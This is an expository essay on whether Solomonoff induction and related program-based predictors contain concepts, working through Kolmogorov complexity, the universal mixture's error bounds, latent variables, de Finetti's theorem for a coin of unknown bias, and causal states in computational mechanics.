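# Whether Solomonoff Induction and Other Program-Based Predictors Contain Concepts

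## What a universal predictor is and what it would mean for it to contain a concept

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Symbols arrive one at a time, and at each step a predictor assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defines a predictor as a function from finite strings of 0s and 1s to probabilities for the next bit. Solomonoff proposed taking every computer program whose output agrees with the data so far, weighting short programs more heavily than long ones, and predicting with the weighted total.

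*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that classification, regression and even learning concepts from examples can be rephrased as predicting a sequence. Yet the definition of Solomonoff's predictor mentions no objects, causes or categories, and people who predict well seem to rely on all of these. Rudolf Carnap, who spent decades on a logic of induction, distinguished evaluating predictions from inventing concepts. According to Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018), Carnap believed that a machine could often compute how strongly evidence supports a given prediction, but that no mechanical procedure could devise a new system of theoretical concepts. Solomonoff's predictor is hard to place in this distinction because it is a fixed rule for going from data to predictions, yet its hypotheses already include every program that a scientist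 with new concepts could write.

### Programs and their lengths

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program. Fix one such machine, U, and write its programs as strings of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a random thousand-digit number with a string of a thousand 9s. A one-line loop prints the 9s. The shortest program for the random number is generally a print command followed by the number itself, so the number's complexity is about equal to its length.

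K depends on the choice of U, but switching to another universal machine V changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every string. This result is called the invariance theorem. It holds because U can run an interpreter for V, which is a program of some fixed length c. Putting the interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for x on U, so K on U exceeds K on V by at most c. The same argument with U and V swapped bounds the difference in the other direction.

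It is debatable how reassuring the theorem is. For any string, however random, one can build a universal machine that has the string built in and gives it complexity 1. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as pathological and propose to admit only "natural" ones, meaning those with a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine, but they concede that nobody has agreed on one. Sterkenburg is more critical, noting that if one picks the string first and the two machines afterwards, the difference between the string's two complexities can be arbitrarily large.

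### The mixture

Now feed U a stream of coin flips in place of a program. Most streams produce nothing of interest, but some make U print a given string x and perhaps carry on. The universal mixture M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, writes it as a sum:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all minimal programs p whose output starts with x

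"Minimal" means that U has read no more of its input than it needed to print x. The weight 2^(−length) is the chance that the coin flips produce that program, so each extra bit halves the weight. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is the conditional probability M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose, for example, that only three programs fit the data so far, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits, and that none needs further input. Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1. If the shortest program prints 0 next and the other two print 1, the predictor gives 0 a probability of 8/11, or about 73%. If a 1 then arrives, the shortest program is permanently ruled out, and the other two determine the next prediction with weights in the ratio 2 : 1. This is ordinary Bayesian updating with programs as hypotheses. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*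 (2026) presents the same construction as a mixture of experts, with every possible program as an expert. One can also write M as a weighted sum over probabilistic hypotheses, which matters when the data come from a random source such as a coin.

Some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing more, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). A distribution that falls short in this way is called a semimeasure. Rescaling M makes the two sides equal, but the rescaled version is even harder to compute.

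### How few errors it makes

The case for M rests on a bound on its errors. In the simplest case, a program of length L generates the whole infinite sequence deterministically. That program always stays in the sum, so M always gives the data seen so far a probability of at least 2^(−L). This probability is at most the product of the probabilities that M gave to each bit that came. Taking logarithms shows that the sum of −ln M(next bit | past) over all steps is at most L ln 2. If M gave the true next bit probability a, the squared error (1 − a)² is at most −½ ln a. The squared errors over the whole sequence therefore add up to at most (ln 2 / 2) L, or about 0.35 L. For a program of 1,000 bits, the total is below 347.

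For data with chance in them, let μ be the source: a probability distribution over sequences that some program can compute. Hutter states Solomonoff's result as follows. The expected squared difference between M's probability for the next bit and μ's own, summed over all steps, satisfies

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ) + a constant

The constant does not depend on μ, and expositions often drop it. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* proves a close relative of this bound using relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The relative entropy at each step bounds the error at that step. These relative entropies add up to the relative entropy of the whole sequence, which is bounded by a quantity that depends on the weight of μ in the mixture. Since the total error over infinitely many steps is finite, the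 errors must approach zero. M therefore learns to predict any computable source, and it learns simple ones quickly.

All of this concerns accuracy, which does not determine how a predictor works internally. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) studies a predictor that replaces the mixture with the one computable distribution that best explains the data so far. Its expected sum of squared errors is also bounded. So a predictor can have a finite expected total error whether it uses a single model at a time or keeps every program consistent with the data.

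M keeps every program that fits the data so far. After a long run of 1s it still assigns a little probability to a 0, so it never gives all its probability to the law "always 1". Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the probability of a 0 is higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a program that prints 1s and switches at step n is shorter when n is a round number.

M is also uncomputable, so nobody can build it and inspect it. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. A predictor that learns every computable sequence therefore cannot be computable. We can approximate M by limiting the length and running time of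 programs, but Sterkenburg observes that any actual prediction method counts as such an approximation on a suitably chosen machine. Calling a learner an approximation to M therefore tells us almost nothing about it until we specify the machine and the limits, which is a serious obstacle to inferring the concepts of brains or neural networks from M.

### Latent variables and internal variables

In statistics, a latent variable is an unobserved variable in a probabilistic model that accounts for dependence among the observed ones. For example, a disease that causes fever and cough might affect one person in ten. Ill people have each symptom with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.1, and within each group the symptoms are independent. Across the population, 17% have a fever and 17% have a cough. If the symptoms were unrelated, 2.9% of people would have both, but the model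 gives 7.3%, and learning that someone has a fever raises the chance of a cough from 17% to 43%. The disease accounts for all of this dependence, because once we know whether someone is ill, learning that they have a fever doesn't change the chance of a cough.

The disease is an explicit latent variable in this model. A table that leaves it out can make exactly the same predictions about symptoms: both symptoms 7.3%, fever alone 9.7%, cough alone 9.7%, neither 73.3%. The table doesn't determine the disease model, because a more common illness, which affects one person in five and produces each symptom with probability 0.59 in the ill and 0.065 in the healthy, gives the same four figures. With a third symptom that depends on the illness in the same way, the table has seven free numbers and the disease model has seven parameters, and in general only one disease model fits the table, apart from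 the choice of which group to call ill.

An internal variable is a quantity that a program stores or computes while it runs, such as the counter in the loop that prints a thousand 9s. The counter has a definite value at every step, but it explains no correlation, whereas a latent variable is included in a probabilistic model because it explains dependence among observations. The counter also belongs to one particular program text, since another program could print the same 9s in a hundred blocks of ten and count blocks instead.

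An internal variable and a latent one can coincide. A program that simulates patients might read some random bits, set a register to "ill" or "well", and then draw each symptom according to the register. The register is then an internal variable that holds the value of the latent one. A second program, with no such register, draws patients straight from the table and produces data with the same statistics. Both contribute to M, with the random bits as the tail of the input. With two symptoms, the programs differ little in length. With ten, the table needs 1,023 numbers and the disease model 21, and since every extra bit halves a program's weight, the program with the register has vastly more weight. This is the best general reason to expect that a program-based predictor will give more weight to programs that contain something like a concept. It is not a proof, because a third program, shorter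 than either, might produce the same statistics in a way that nobody would recognise as involving a disease.

### Three views of what a concept is

Whether the register counts as a concept depends on what concepts are, and philosophers disagree about that. Margolis and Laurence (2023) distinguish three main positions in *Concepts*.

The default view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations from which a mind builds its thoughts. If Sue concludes that Dave is taller than Ben because she believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, then on this view her head contains symbols for Dave, Cathy, Ben and "taller", and the inference works on those symbols. Defenders argue that nothing else explains how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, or how a physical process in a brain can also be reasoning.

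On a rival view, a concept is an ability. Having the concept CAT might just mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Supporters of this view doubt that inner symbols explain anything. Michael Dummett argued that an image or word in the mind would itself need interpreting, so appealing to one only moves the problem into the mind. Opponents reply that the ability also needs explaining, and that the best explanation will probably mention representations.

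Other philosophers take concepts to be abstract objects, the meanings of words. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to the same man but have different meanings. Christopher Peacocke adds that the same concept may have different mental representations in different people, and that there may be concepts no human will ever acquire.

The question about M changes with each position. Suppose a computable source generates encoded pictures, each followed by a label such as "cat". By the error bound, M comes to predict the labels about as well as anyone who knew the source could. On the ability view, this may nearly settle whether M has the concept of a cat, because M tells cats from other things and its predictions reflect whatever inferences about cats bear on later data. Rathmanner and Hutter come close to this view when they say that, from a purely utilitarian point of view, only the predictions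 matter, not the models.

On the representation view, the same predictive success doesn't settle whether a predictor contains a concept, because that depends on its internals. The table of symptoms predicts perfectly without representing the disease. Margolis and Laurence report a similar example from Daniel Dennett, in which we can sensibly say that a chess computer thinks it should bring its queen out early, even though we know from its program that it has no representation with that content. Much of the technical work is also concerned with structure. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) surveys the use of programs as a universal way of representing concepts, and *Condensation*, a post on Sam Eisenstat's theory of that name, treats forming concepts as positing latent variables. If concepts are instead abstract objects, a predictor would have to stand in the right relation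 to such an object, and two predictors with quite different programs might both do so.

### Four tests

None of the three positions includes a procedure for checking whether a particular predictor contains a concept. The cases below therefore use four working tests chosen for this report, which are not an established set in the literature. A predictor can pass some of them and fail others.

A concept is *recoverable* if its value can be computed from the predictor's state. In the example, that value will usually be a probability. A person with both symptoms is ill with probability 0.88 under the first disease model and 0.95 under the model with the more common illness. The table supports both answers equally, so with two symptoms the probability cannot be recovered from it.

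The test depends heavily on what counts as the state. M's state is the history it has seen plus the fixed machine, so anything computable from the data is trivially computable from the state. The test is therefore informative only if the concept must be computed from the predictions, or by a short decoder. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that distributions with similar predictions can differ in what can be computed from them. For every distribution that gives each finite string positive probability, there is a second whose probabilities are always within a factor of two of the first's, but which no program can compute from the first. The construction encodes an uncomputable sequence of bits in small adjustments to the forecasts, with at most one adjustment along any path. The proof concerns arbitrary distributions and does not settle whether optimal predictors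 can differ in this way.

Kusum also proves a positive result for a variant of Solomonoff induction whose programs may consult a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs that can themselves consult it. In this setting, one can build an optimal predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in its class. The construction reserves certain histories as storage and encodes the hypotheses in the forecasts made there, so recovering a hypothesis may require asking for predictions after histories that never occur. Whether hypotheses can be recovered can therefore depend on how the predictor was built, and building it this way reduces accuracy by at most a constant.

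*Separateness* means that the concept occupies a part that one can remove, or reuse alone. The register passes this test because one can delete it and see what breaks, or attach an eleventh symptom to it without touching the other ten. The table has no such part, since a change in how common the disease is would alter every entry. The test is harder to apply to M because removing one program does not remove what it computes. If one deletes the shortest program that simulates the disease, slightly longer programs that do the same thing remain in the sum, so the predictions hardly suffer in the long run.

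*Agreement* means that other good predictors of the same data hold something that can be translated into the concept. Peacocke's remark about different people's representations is the reason to require translation rather than identity. A concept that only one predictor could have would be of little use for talking to anyone else, which is the problem the customer and the bartender face in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*. Good prediction does not guarantee agreement. Any two versions of Solomonoff's predictor converge to the same probabilities on data from a computable source, but Sterkenburg notes that for every pair there are also sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other. Kusum has a favourable result for the restricted case where two predictors are both optimal for the same class and every hypothesis in the class is recoverable from either. The length of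 a hypothesis's shortest description in terms of one predictor then differs from its length in terms of the other by at most a constant.

A program *uses* a concept if its predictions depend on the concept and the concept carries over to new tasks. The first condition is needed because a program may contain a register that tracks the disease faithfully but that no later step reads. One could recover the value and remove the register cleanly without changing the predictions. To test for dependence, one changes the value during the run and sees whether the predictions change.

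M has a natural measure for the second half. Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound on future errors that depends mainly on K(μ | x), the length of the shortest program for the source given the history x as extra input. That length is small if the past contains what a new task needs. In their example, a sequence repeats one complicated image of about a million bits. The bound on errors is of the order of a million before the image first appears and tiny afterwards, because a program for the rest of the sequence only has to copy the image. The example also shows a weakness in the test, since copying works perfectly well for the next repetition but requires no concept of anything in the image.

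## How a coin of unknown bias gives a predictor a latent variable it never names

A coin of unknown bias is about the simplest source of data that people naturally describe using a hidden quantity. Suppose it lands heads 70 times in 100 flips. After s heads in n flips, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip, which here is 71/102, or about 0.696. The rule uses only the two counts and has no term for the coin's bias.

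Now suppose instead that the coin has a fixed but unknown probability θ of landing heads, and that every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. For a given θ, a particular sequence x with s heads and f tails has probability θ^s (1 − θ)^f. Averaging over all values of θ gives

P(x) = ∫₀¹ θ^s (1 − θ)^f dθ = s! f! / (s + f + 1)!

The probability that the next flip is heads equals the probability of x followed by heads divided by the probability of x. Most factors cancel, leaving (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of heads in x and n is the number of flips. This is Laplace's rule, and Rathmanner and Hutter derive it this way.

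Two different programs can generate the flips. The first draws a bias θ uniformly between 0 and 1, stores it, and flips a coin with that bias forever. The second starts with a box that holds one heads ticket and one tails ticket. It repeatedly draws a ticket at random, reports it, and puts it back with a new ticket of the same kind. After 70 heads and 30 tails, the box holds 102 tickets, 71 of them heads. Nothing in the second program represents a bias, but each sequence has the same probability under both programs. For example, the probability of heads, heads, tails is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 in the ticket program and ∫₀¹ θ²(1 − θ) dθ = 1/12 in the first.

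The flips depend on one another. The first flip is heads with probability 1/2, but if it is heads, the second is heads with probability 2/3. The variable θ accounts for this dependence, as the disease did for fever and cough, even when the ticket program produced the flips.

### De Finetti's theorem

The sequence tails, heads, heads also has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. Under Laplace's rule, the probability of a sequence depends only on how many heads and tails it contains, not on their order. Statisticians call a sequence of random variables exchangeable if reordering any finite number of them leaves their joint probabilities unchanged.

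Bruno de Finetti proved around 1930 that every infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s has a latent variable like θ, a random quantity between 0 and 1. Given its value, the observations are independent flips of a coin with that bias. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) gives a general version, which adds that the distribution of the latent is unique and that observed frequencies converge to its value. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) points out that in the binary case, the forecast for the next observation is always the expected value of θ given the past. So 71/102 is an average over possible biases, even if no one computed it that way.

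The theorem requires an infinite sequence. Suppose a box holds one white and one black ball, and both are drawn without replacement. White-black and black-white each have probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. But if the draws were independent given a latent bias θ toward white, the probability of two whites would be the average of θ². That probability is zero, so θ would have to be 0. Two blacks are also impossible, so θ would have to be 1 as well, which is a contradiction.

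We can check for exchangeability from the forecasts alone. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient: the forecast must not depend on the order of past observations, and swapping the next two observations must not change their joint probability. Laplace's rule meets the second condition because heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads both have probability (s + 1)(f + 1) / ((n + 2)(n + 3)). So we can establish that the ticket program's output has a latent variable without looking inside the program.

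The referent of θ is less clear. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) describes predictivism, the view that one should start from a single probability distribution over observations and introduce parameters only where convenient. Fortini and Petrone give the example of drawing balls, with replacement, from an urn whose mix of colours is unknown. The prior describes the information of the person making the predictions, not a random process that chose the mix. The latent variable in de Finetti's theorem is therefore part of the predictor's probabilities, and the theorem does not require the world to contain a matching object.

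### What carries over to the universal mixture

The theorem doesn't apply to M, because M is not exchangeable. A program of fixed length prints one tail followed by heads forever, so M assigns "one tail, then n heads" at least some fixed positive probability, however large n is. But Rathmanner and Hutter show that M's probability of a tail after n heads is about 2^(−K(n)), which is arbitrarily small for suitable n. So the same flips in a different order can have very different probabilities.

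M also fails a weaker condition, which is that, at every point, all future observations have the same distribution given the past. Fortini and Petrone report that a sequence meeting this condition becomes exchangeable in the limit. After a long alternation of heads and tails, M gives a high probability to heads on one of the next two flips and to tails on the other.

M does keep a guarantee called dominance. The Laplace mixture, meaning the distribution P above, is itself something that a program can compute, so it is one of the hypotheses in M. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, state the consequence in general form. For the coin it is

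M(x) ≥ 2^(−L) P(x), for every string x

where L is the length of the code that names a machine generating the Laplace mixture. L doesn't depend on the data.

Code lengths measure how much this helps. A predictor that assigns probability P to a string can be used to encode that string in about −log₂ P bits. The table compares three ways of encoding coin flips that are 70% heads.

| | 100 flips | 10,000 flips |
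|---|---|---|
| Copying the flips literally | 100 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Laplace's rule | 91.3 bits | 8,819 bits |
| Bias known to be 0.7 | 88.1 bits | 8,813 bits |

Not knowing the bias adds 3.1 bits to the predictor's total loss over 100 flips and 6.4 bits over 10,000. This extra loss grows only as half the logarithm of the number of flips.

By dominance, M's code length for the 100 flips is at most 91.3 + L bits. This bound is weak, since Laplace's rule beats literal copying by less than 9 bits here and L could easily be several hundred. With L = 300, and ignoring the short instruction for copying, the rule's total code becomes shorter than the copied string after roughly 2,600 flips. At 10,000 flips the rule's code is about 1,180 bits shorter before adding L, so M must give the data far more probability than literal copying would. For short strings, whether M predicts a biased coin sensibly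 can depend on the choice of universal machine.

The bias can enter M in more than one way. One hypothesis fixes θ at 0.7. It encodes the 100 flips in 3.1 fewer bits than Laplace's rule, but its description has to specify 0.7. If the candidates are the nine biases from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, picking one takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, so the two hypotheses have nearly equal total code lengths. Most values of θ are not computable numbers, so no program can specify them exactly. Rathmanner and Hutter note that this matters little, since the Laplace mixture is computable even though most of the biases it averages over are not. For any true bias, M's expected code length exceeds that of the Laplace mixture by at most a constant.

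### Drawing a hypothesis first and the data second

Although de Finetti's theorem fails for M, M has a latent variable of its own. The introduction defined M by feeding random bits to a universal machine. An exactly equivalent definition draws a probabilistic hypothesis at random and then draws the data from it.

The proof depends on how a universal machine U reads its input. The first part of the input, I(i), names one machine T_i from a list of all machines, in a code whose words show where they end. U then runs T_i on the remaining bits. Each program that produces output has exactly one such form, so Wood and colleagues can split the sum that defines M according to the machine named:

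M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(I(i))) λ_i(x), over all machines i

Here λ_i(x) is the probability that T_i, when its input consists of fair coin flips, prints something beginning with x.

The λ_i cover every hypothesis in the class, which consists of the semimeasures that some program can approximate from below by outputting ever better lower estimates of each probability. Running any machine on random bits gives such a semimeasure. Conversely, for any such semimeasure, we can build a machine that produces it from random bits. The machine runs the program that approximates the semimeasure, and each time the estimate for a string rises, it assigns more input sequences to that string. In the limit, the share of inputs that make the machine print a string equals the string's probability. So when U is fed random bits, the first bits pick the hypothesis λ_i with probability 2^(−length(I(i))), and the rest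 generate data from it. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* compares this to drawing the probabilistic laws of a universe and then drawing its history.

Suppose a toy machine has only three hypotheses: input 0 stands for a fair coin, 10 for a coin that always lands heads, and 11 for the Laplace mixture, with prior weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The 100 flips rule out the second hypothesis. Their probability is 2^(−100) under the fair coin and about 2^(−91.3) under the Laplace mixture, so with the prior weights included, the odds are about 214 to 1 for the Laplace mixture. The machine's probability for heads is then 0.695, slightly below the 0.696 from Laplace's rule alone.

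Wood and colleagues also argue the converse, that every mixture of all the hypotheses is the M of some universal machine, as long as the weights are positive and a program can approximate them from below. They split each weight into powers of 1/2 and give the hypothesis code words of matching lengths. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, found a gap in this step. A list of machines can generate every distribution while leaving out some machines, so the machine built from the list might not be universal. Putting a universal machine on the list, in a position where it generates the required distribution, fixes this.

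The hypothesis index i is thus a latent variable that appears in the second definition of M but not in the first. A predictor can predict well without having this structure. Wood and colleagues construct one that dominates every hypothesis in the class, which is enough for the usual convergence results, but is not a mixture of all of them. Their counterexample relies on a technicality. Some hypotheses print nothing, so a true mixture must lose a little probability before the first symbol, while their predictor loses none.

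### Why the index is a poor candidate for a concept

If the data are years of video from a street camera, a single value of i specifies the laws of optics, the position of the camera and the behavior of the local pigeons. The mixture does not separate these or record that two hypotheses share the same optics. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Young calls Solomonoff induction "monolithic" because it treats hypotheses separately and compares them only by their outputs.

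Young's proposal brings M closer to de Finetti for a dataset of many strings whose order carries no information. Applying M to the strings joined into one long sequence would make their order matter, for example if someone had sorted them first. Young instead puts a prior over universal machines and treats the strings as independent draws given the machine. If each string is a single flip, each machine acts as a coin with its own bias, apart from the probability lost to programs that print nothing. The machine is then a latent variable in de Finetti's sense. For a single string, Young proves that the hierarchical priors are exactly the Solomonoff priors. The motivation from de Finetti's theorem assumes, as Young states, that a computability result for exchangeable real-valued sequences extends to strings. The latent variable is still an entire machine, so the hierarchy solves the problem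 of order but not the lumping.

Knowing the index also need not make the observations independent. Coin flips are independent given the bias, but if the index picks out the Laplace mixture, later flips still depend on earlier ones. Knowing the index can even remove none of the dependence, because U is on its own list of machines. One value of the index therefore picks out U, and given that value the data have the same distribution M as before.

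U reads the index before the remaining bits, so the end of I(i) is a definite place in the input, but that place need not separate the regularities in the data from the noise. *Variational Solomonoff Induction* (2021) describes a version of the theory in which a hypothesis is a sampling program followed by an endless string of random bits, which suggests that the program contains the regularities and the bits contain the noise. But if i names a second universal machine, the description of the coin comes after the boundary, among the supposedly random bits. The program that draws θ at the start also takes the bias from its random input. And a machine T_i could have the first 50 flips built in, which would put noise into the index. All of these programs can print the same 100 flips, and the flips alone do not determine which one to prefer. Theories of two-part descriptions are attempts to find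 a principled way to separate regularities from noise in a single string.

Even the fairness of the random input is a convention. Sterkenburg proves that universal machines yield the same class of mixtures when their input comes from a biased coin instead of a fair one, or from almost any other computable source that gives no single infinite sequence positive probability. So a property such as "all inputs of equal length are equally likely" depends on how we present M, and we can't use it to determine which bits are really noise.

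### The bias and the index under the four tests

One can recover the distribution of the coin's bias θ from Laplace's rule by using more than one forecast. The rule gives the next flip the same probability of heads, 71/102, after 70 heads in 100 flips and after 141 heads in 202, although the larger sample leaves less uncertainty about θ. Forecasts for several flips differ between the two cases. The probability that the next k flips are all heads equals the average of θ^k given the data, and these averages for all k determine the whole distribution of θ. Fortini and Petrone describe another method, which is to draw the next flip from the forecast, add it to the data and repeat many times. The eventual frequency of heads is approximately a random draw of θ given the original data. After 70 heads in 100 flips, repeated runs would give frequencies that average 0.696 with a standard deviation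 of about 0.045.

*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) applies the same idea to a patient's mental state, which is hard to define as a variable. A model that predicts the patient's answers can simulate many continuations of the interview, and the variation among them measures how uncertain the model is about the patient. This works only if the question-and-answer pairs are exchangeable.

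M's forecasts for a coin with a computable bias converge to that bias, so one can recover the bias from M as well. But M's predictions do not determine the distribution of the index, whereas de Finetti's latent has a unique distribution. A discussion under Lang's post considers a hypothesis that is an equal mixture of two others. Giving all three a weight of 1/3 produces the same predictions as giving the two components 1/2 each and the mixture 0. Sterkenburg shows more generally that any given M can be represented with quite different weights on the same list of hypotheses.

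Whether the bias is a separate part depends on which program produces the flips. In the program with a register, setting θ to 0.2 after the hundredth flip makes heads come up one time in five from then on. The ticket program has no exact equivalent. Filling the box with 20 heads tickets and 80 tails tickets makes the next flip heads with probability 0.2, but later draws change the proportions, and the long-run frequency typically ends up about four percentage points away. With 20,000 and 80,000 tickets, the gap shrinks to about a tenth of a percentage point. Since the two programs make identical predictions, testing their forecasts can't show which one has the removable part. The index is more obviously not a separate part, because replacing it replaces the entire hypothesis.

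The bias does best on agreement between predictors, because the limiting frequency of heads is a fact about the infinite sequence. Predictors with different priors can assign different probabilities to its values and still refer to the same quantity. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a predictor that puts half its prior weight on a coin that always lands heads. After 100 heads in a row, it gives a probability of about 99% to heads for ever, while Laplace's rule gives that outcome probability zero. Each predictor's θ still translates directly into the other's. This translation depends on unlimited flips, since a single flip carries very little information about the bias. Single flips cause trouble for the algorithmic version of condensation for the same reason. The index values of two predictors have no comparable translation, because their lists may number the hypotheses differently and the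 weights are not unique.

Forecasts in the register program depend on θ directly, and those in the ticket program depend on the counts that summarise the evidence about θ. What the predictor has learned also carries over to further flips. Starting with no data, Laplace's rule needs 3.1 more bits to encode 100 flips with 70 heads than a predictor that knows the bias. If the same coin then gives another 70 heads in 100, the rule needs only about half a bit more than that predictor for the new flips. M could in principle reuse the bias for a less familiar task, such as predicting a new series from the same coin with the labels reversed, since a short program can count the heads in the history and swap the labels. But M can't reuse the index for the first series as a whole, because the new series needs a different hypothesis that happens to share one number with the old one.

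## What every exact predictor of a process with hidden states must keep track of

A coin's bias is fixed, but other sources have a hidden state that can change with each symbol, so a predictor has to track it. The even process, a standard small example, has two hidden states, A and B. From A it emits 0 and stays in A, or emits 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. From B it always emits 1 and returns to A. A typical stretch of output is 0110011110110.

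Only A can emit a 0, and the process stays in A when it does. A 1 moves it from A to B, and a second 1 moves it back, so every run of 1s between two 0s has even length. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* lists the minimal strings that can never occur: 010, 01110, and every other string made of an odd number of 1s with a 0 on each side. The list is infinite, and no source whose next symbol depends only on the last k symbols can generate this process, however large k is.

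Suppose a predictor sees only the last ten symbols. If they include a 0, it can count the ones since the latest 0. An even count means that the process is in A, where 0 and 1 are equally likely, and an odd count means that it is in B, where a 1 is certain. If all ten symbols are ones, the predictor can't tell which state the process is in. Its best forecast then gives 0 a probability of 1/3, although the true probability is 1/2 in A and zero in B. This happens about once in 32 steps, and each time, not knowing the state adds a quarter of a bit to the predictor's loss on average. Over 10,000 symbols the added loss is about 79 bits. A window of twenty symbols cuts it to about 2.5 bits, but no finite window removes it.

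A single bit of memory does better than any window. The predictor can keep a flag that it sets to 0 at every 0 and flips at every 1. From the first 0 onward, the flag is 0 when the process is in A and 1 when it is in B, so the forecasts are exactly right.

### Causal states

James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced a general way to find what a predictor needs to remember in 1989, and the theory that grew out of it goes by the name of computational mechanics. It calls two pasts x and y equivalent if they give the same probabilities to every possible future:

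P(future | x) = P(future | y), for futures of every length

A causal state is a class of equivalent pasts. In the even process, one causal state contains all pasts that end in a 0 followed by an even number of ones (possibly none), and another contains those that end in a 0 followed by an odd number. These match the hidden states A and B, although the definition refers only to observed symbols. For the coin of unknown bias, two finite pasts are equivalent when they contain the same number of heads and the same number of tails, so the two counts stored by Laplace's rule are exactly what prediction requires.

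These states are called "causal" partly for convenience. Shalizi and Shalizi say in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* that it is unclear whether the states are causes in any strong sense.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved three theorems about causal states. The current causal state predicts the future as well as the entire past does, which makes it a sufficient statistic. No equally predictive set of states has a lower entropy, which measures the average memory the states take up, in bits. Any equally predictive set with the same entropy is a relabelling of the causal states, ignoring pasts that have probability zero. The theorems assume that the source's statistics don't change over time and that we know its probabilities exactly.

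The entropy of the causal states is the statistical complexity of the process. The even process leaves A half the time and spends only one step in B before returning, so it spends 2/3 of its time in A and 1/3 in B. Its statistical complexity is therefore

(2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 ≈ 0.918 bits

The entropy rate, by contrast, measures how uncertain the next symbol remains even for the best possible predictor. That uncertainty is one bit in A and zero in B, and the process is in A two-thirds of the time, so the entropy rate is 2/3 bit per symbol. A coin with a known bias of 0.7 is harder to predict, at 0.881 bits per flip, but its statistical complexity is zero because past flips don't help predict the next one.

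### Why an exact predictor has to hold the causal state

Consider a predictor that keeps a running state r. It forecasts the next symbol from r alone, and when the symbol arrives it computes a new r from the old one and the symbol. Suppose that its forecasts are always exactly right, and that two pasts x and y leave it in the same state. Its forecasts for the next symbol are then the same after x as after y. If the next symbol is a, both pasts lead to the same new state, so the forecasts after xa and ya agree as well, and so on for as long as we like. The probability of any continuation is a product of such forecasts. For example,

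P(abc | x) = P(a | x) P(b | xa) P(c | xab)

Every factor stays the same if we replace x with y. Every future therefore has the same probability after either past, so the two pasts belong to the same causal state. This means the predictor's state determines the causal state, whatever else the predictor stores.

This argument depends on the updating as well as on correct next-symbol forecasts. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* also describes a process that emits two fair random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so a predictor that had to forecast only the second bit could discard the first. If it must also forecast the third bit correctly, it has to keep the first bit while forecasting the second.

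Shalizi and Crutchfield give a version that doesn't assume updating. If a predictor's state grouped together pasts that lead to different distributions over futures, its forecast would be an average of those distributions. That average is more uncertain than the individual distributions are on average, so the predictor would do worse than one that used the causal states.

The argument depends on exact prediction. A predictor that uses only the last ten symbols does almost as well on the even process as an exact one, but it can't distinguish A from B after a long run of ones. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the causal state is easy to read off from r, since the function from r to the causal state may be complicated.

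### Programs that forecast alike

The table shows three programs that make identical forecasts for the even process after the first 0. "Memory" is the long-run entropy of what the program stores.

| Program | Stores | When a 0 arrives | When a 1 arrives | Forecasts a certain 1 if | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | one bit b | set b to 0 | flip b | b = 1 | 0.918 bits |
| Counter | n, the number of ones since the last 0 | set n to 0 | add 1 to n | n is odd | 2.918 bits |
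| Clock | bits t and s | flip t, then copy t to s | flip t | t and s differ | 1.918 bits |

The flag b is the remainder when we divide the counter n by 2, so we can compute b from n, but we can't recover n from b, since b = 1 after one 1 and also after seven 1s. In the clock program, the hidden state depends on whether the bits t and s agree, and neither bit alone carries any information about it. The bit t alternates whatever the data are, and s records only whether the last 0 came at an odd or an even step.

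The forecasts determine which pasts a program must distinguish, but not how it encodes the difference or what else it stores. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that one can elaborate a model's internal states without limit while it still generates the same data. *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States* gives an extreme example, a model that uses three internal states to generate fair coin flips. All three belong to a single causal state because distinguishing them doesn't improve prediction.

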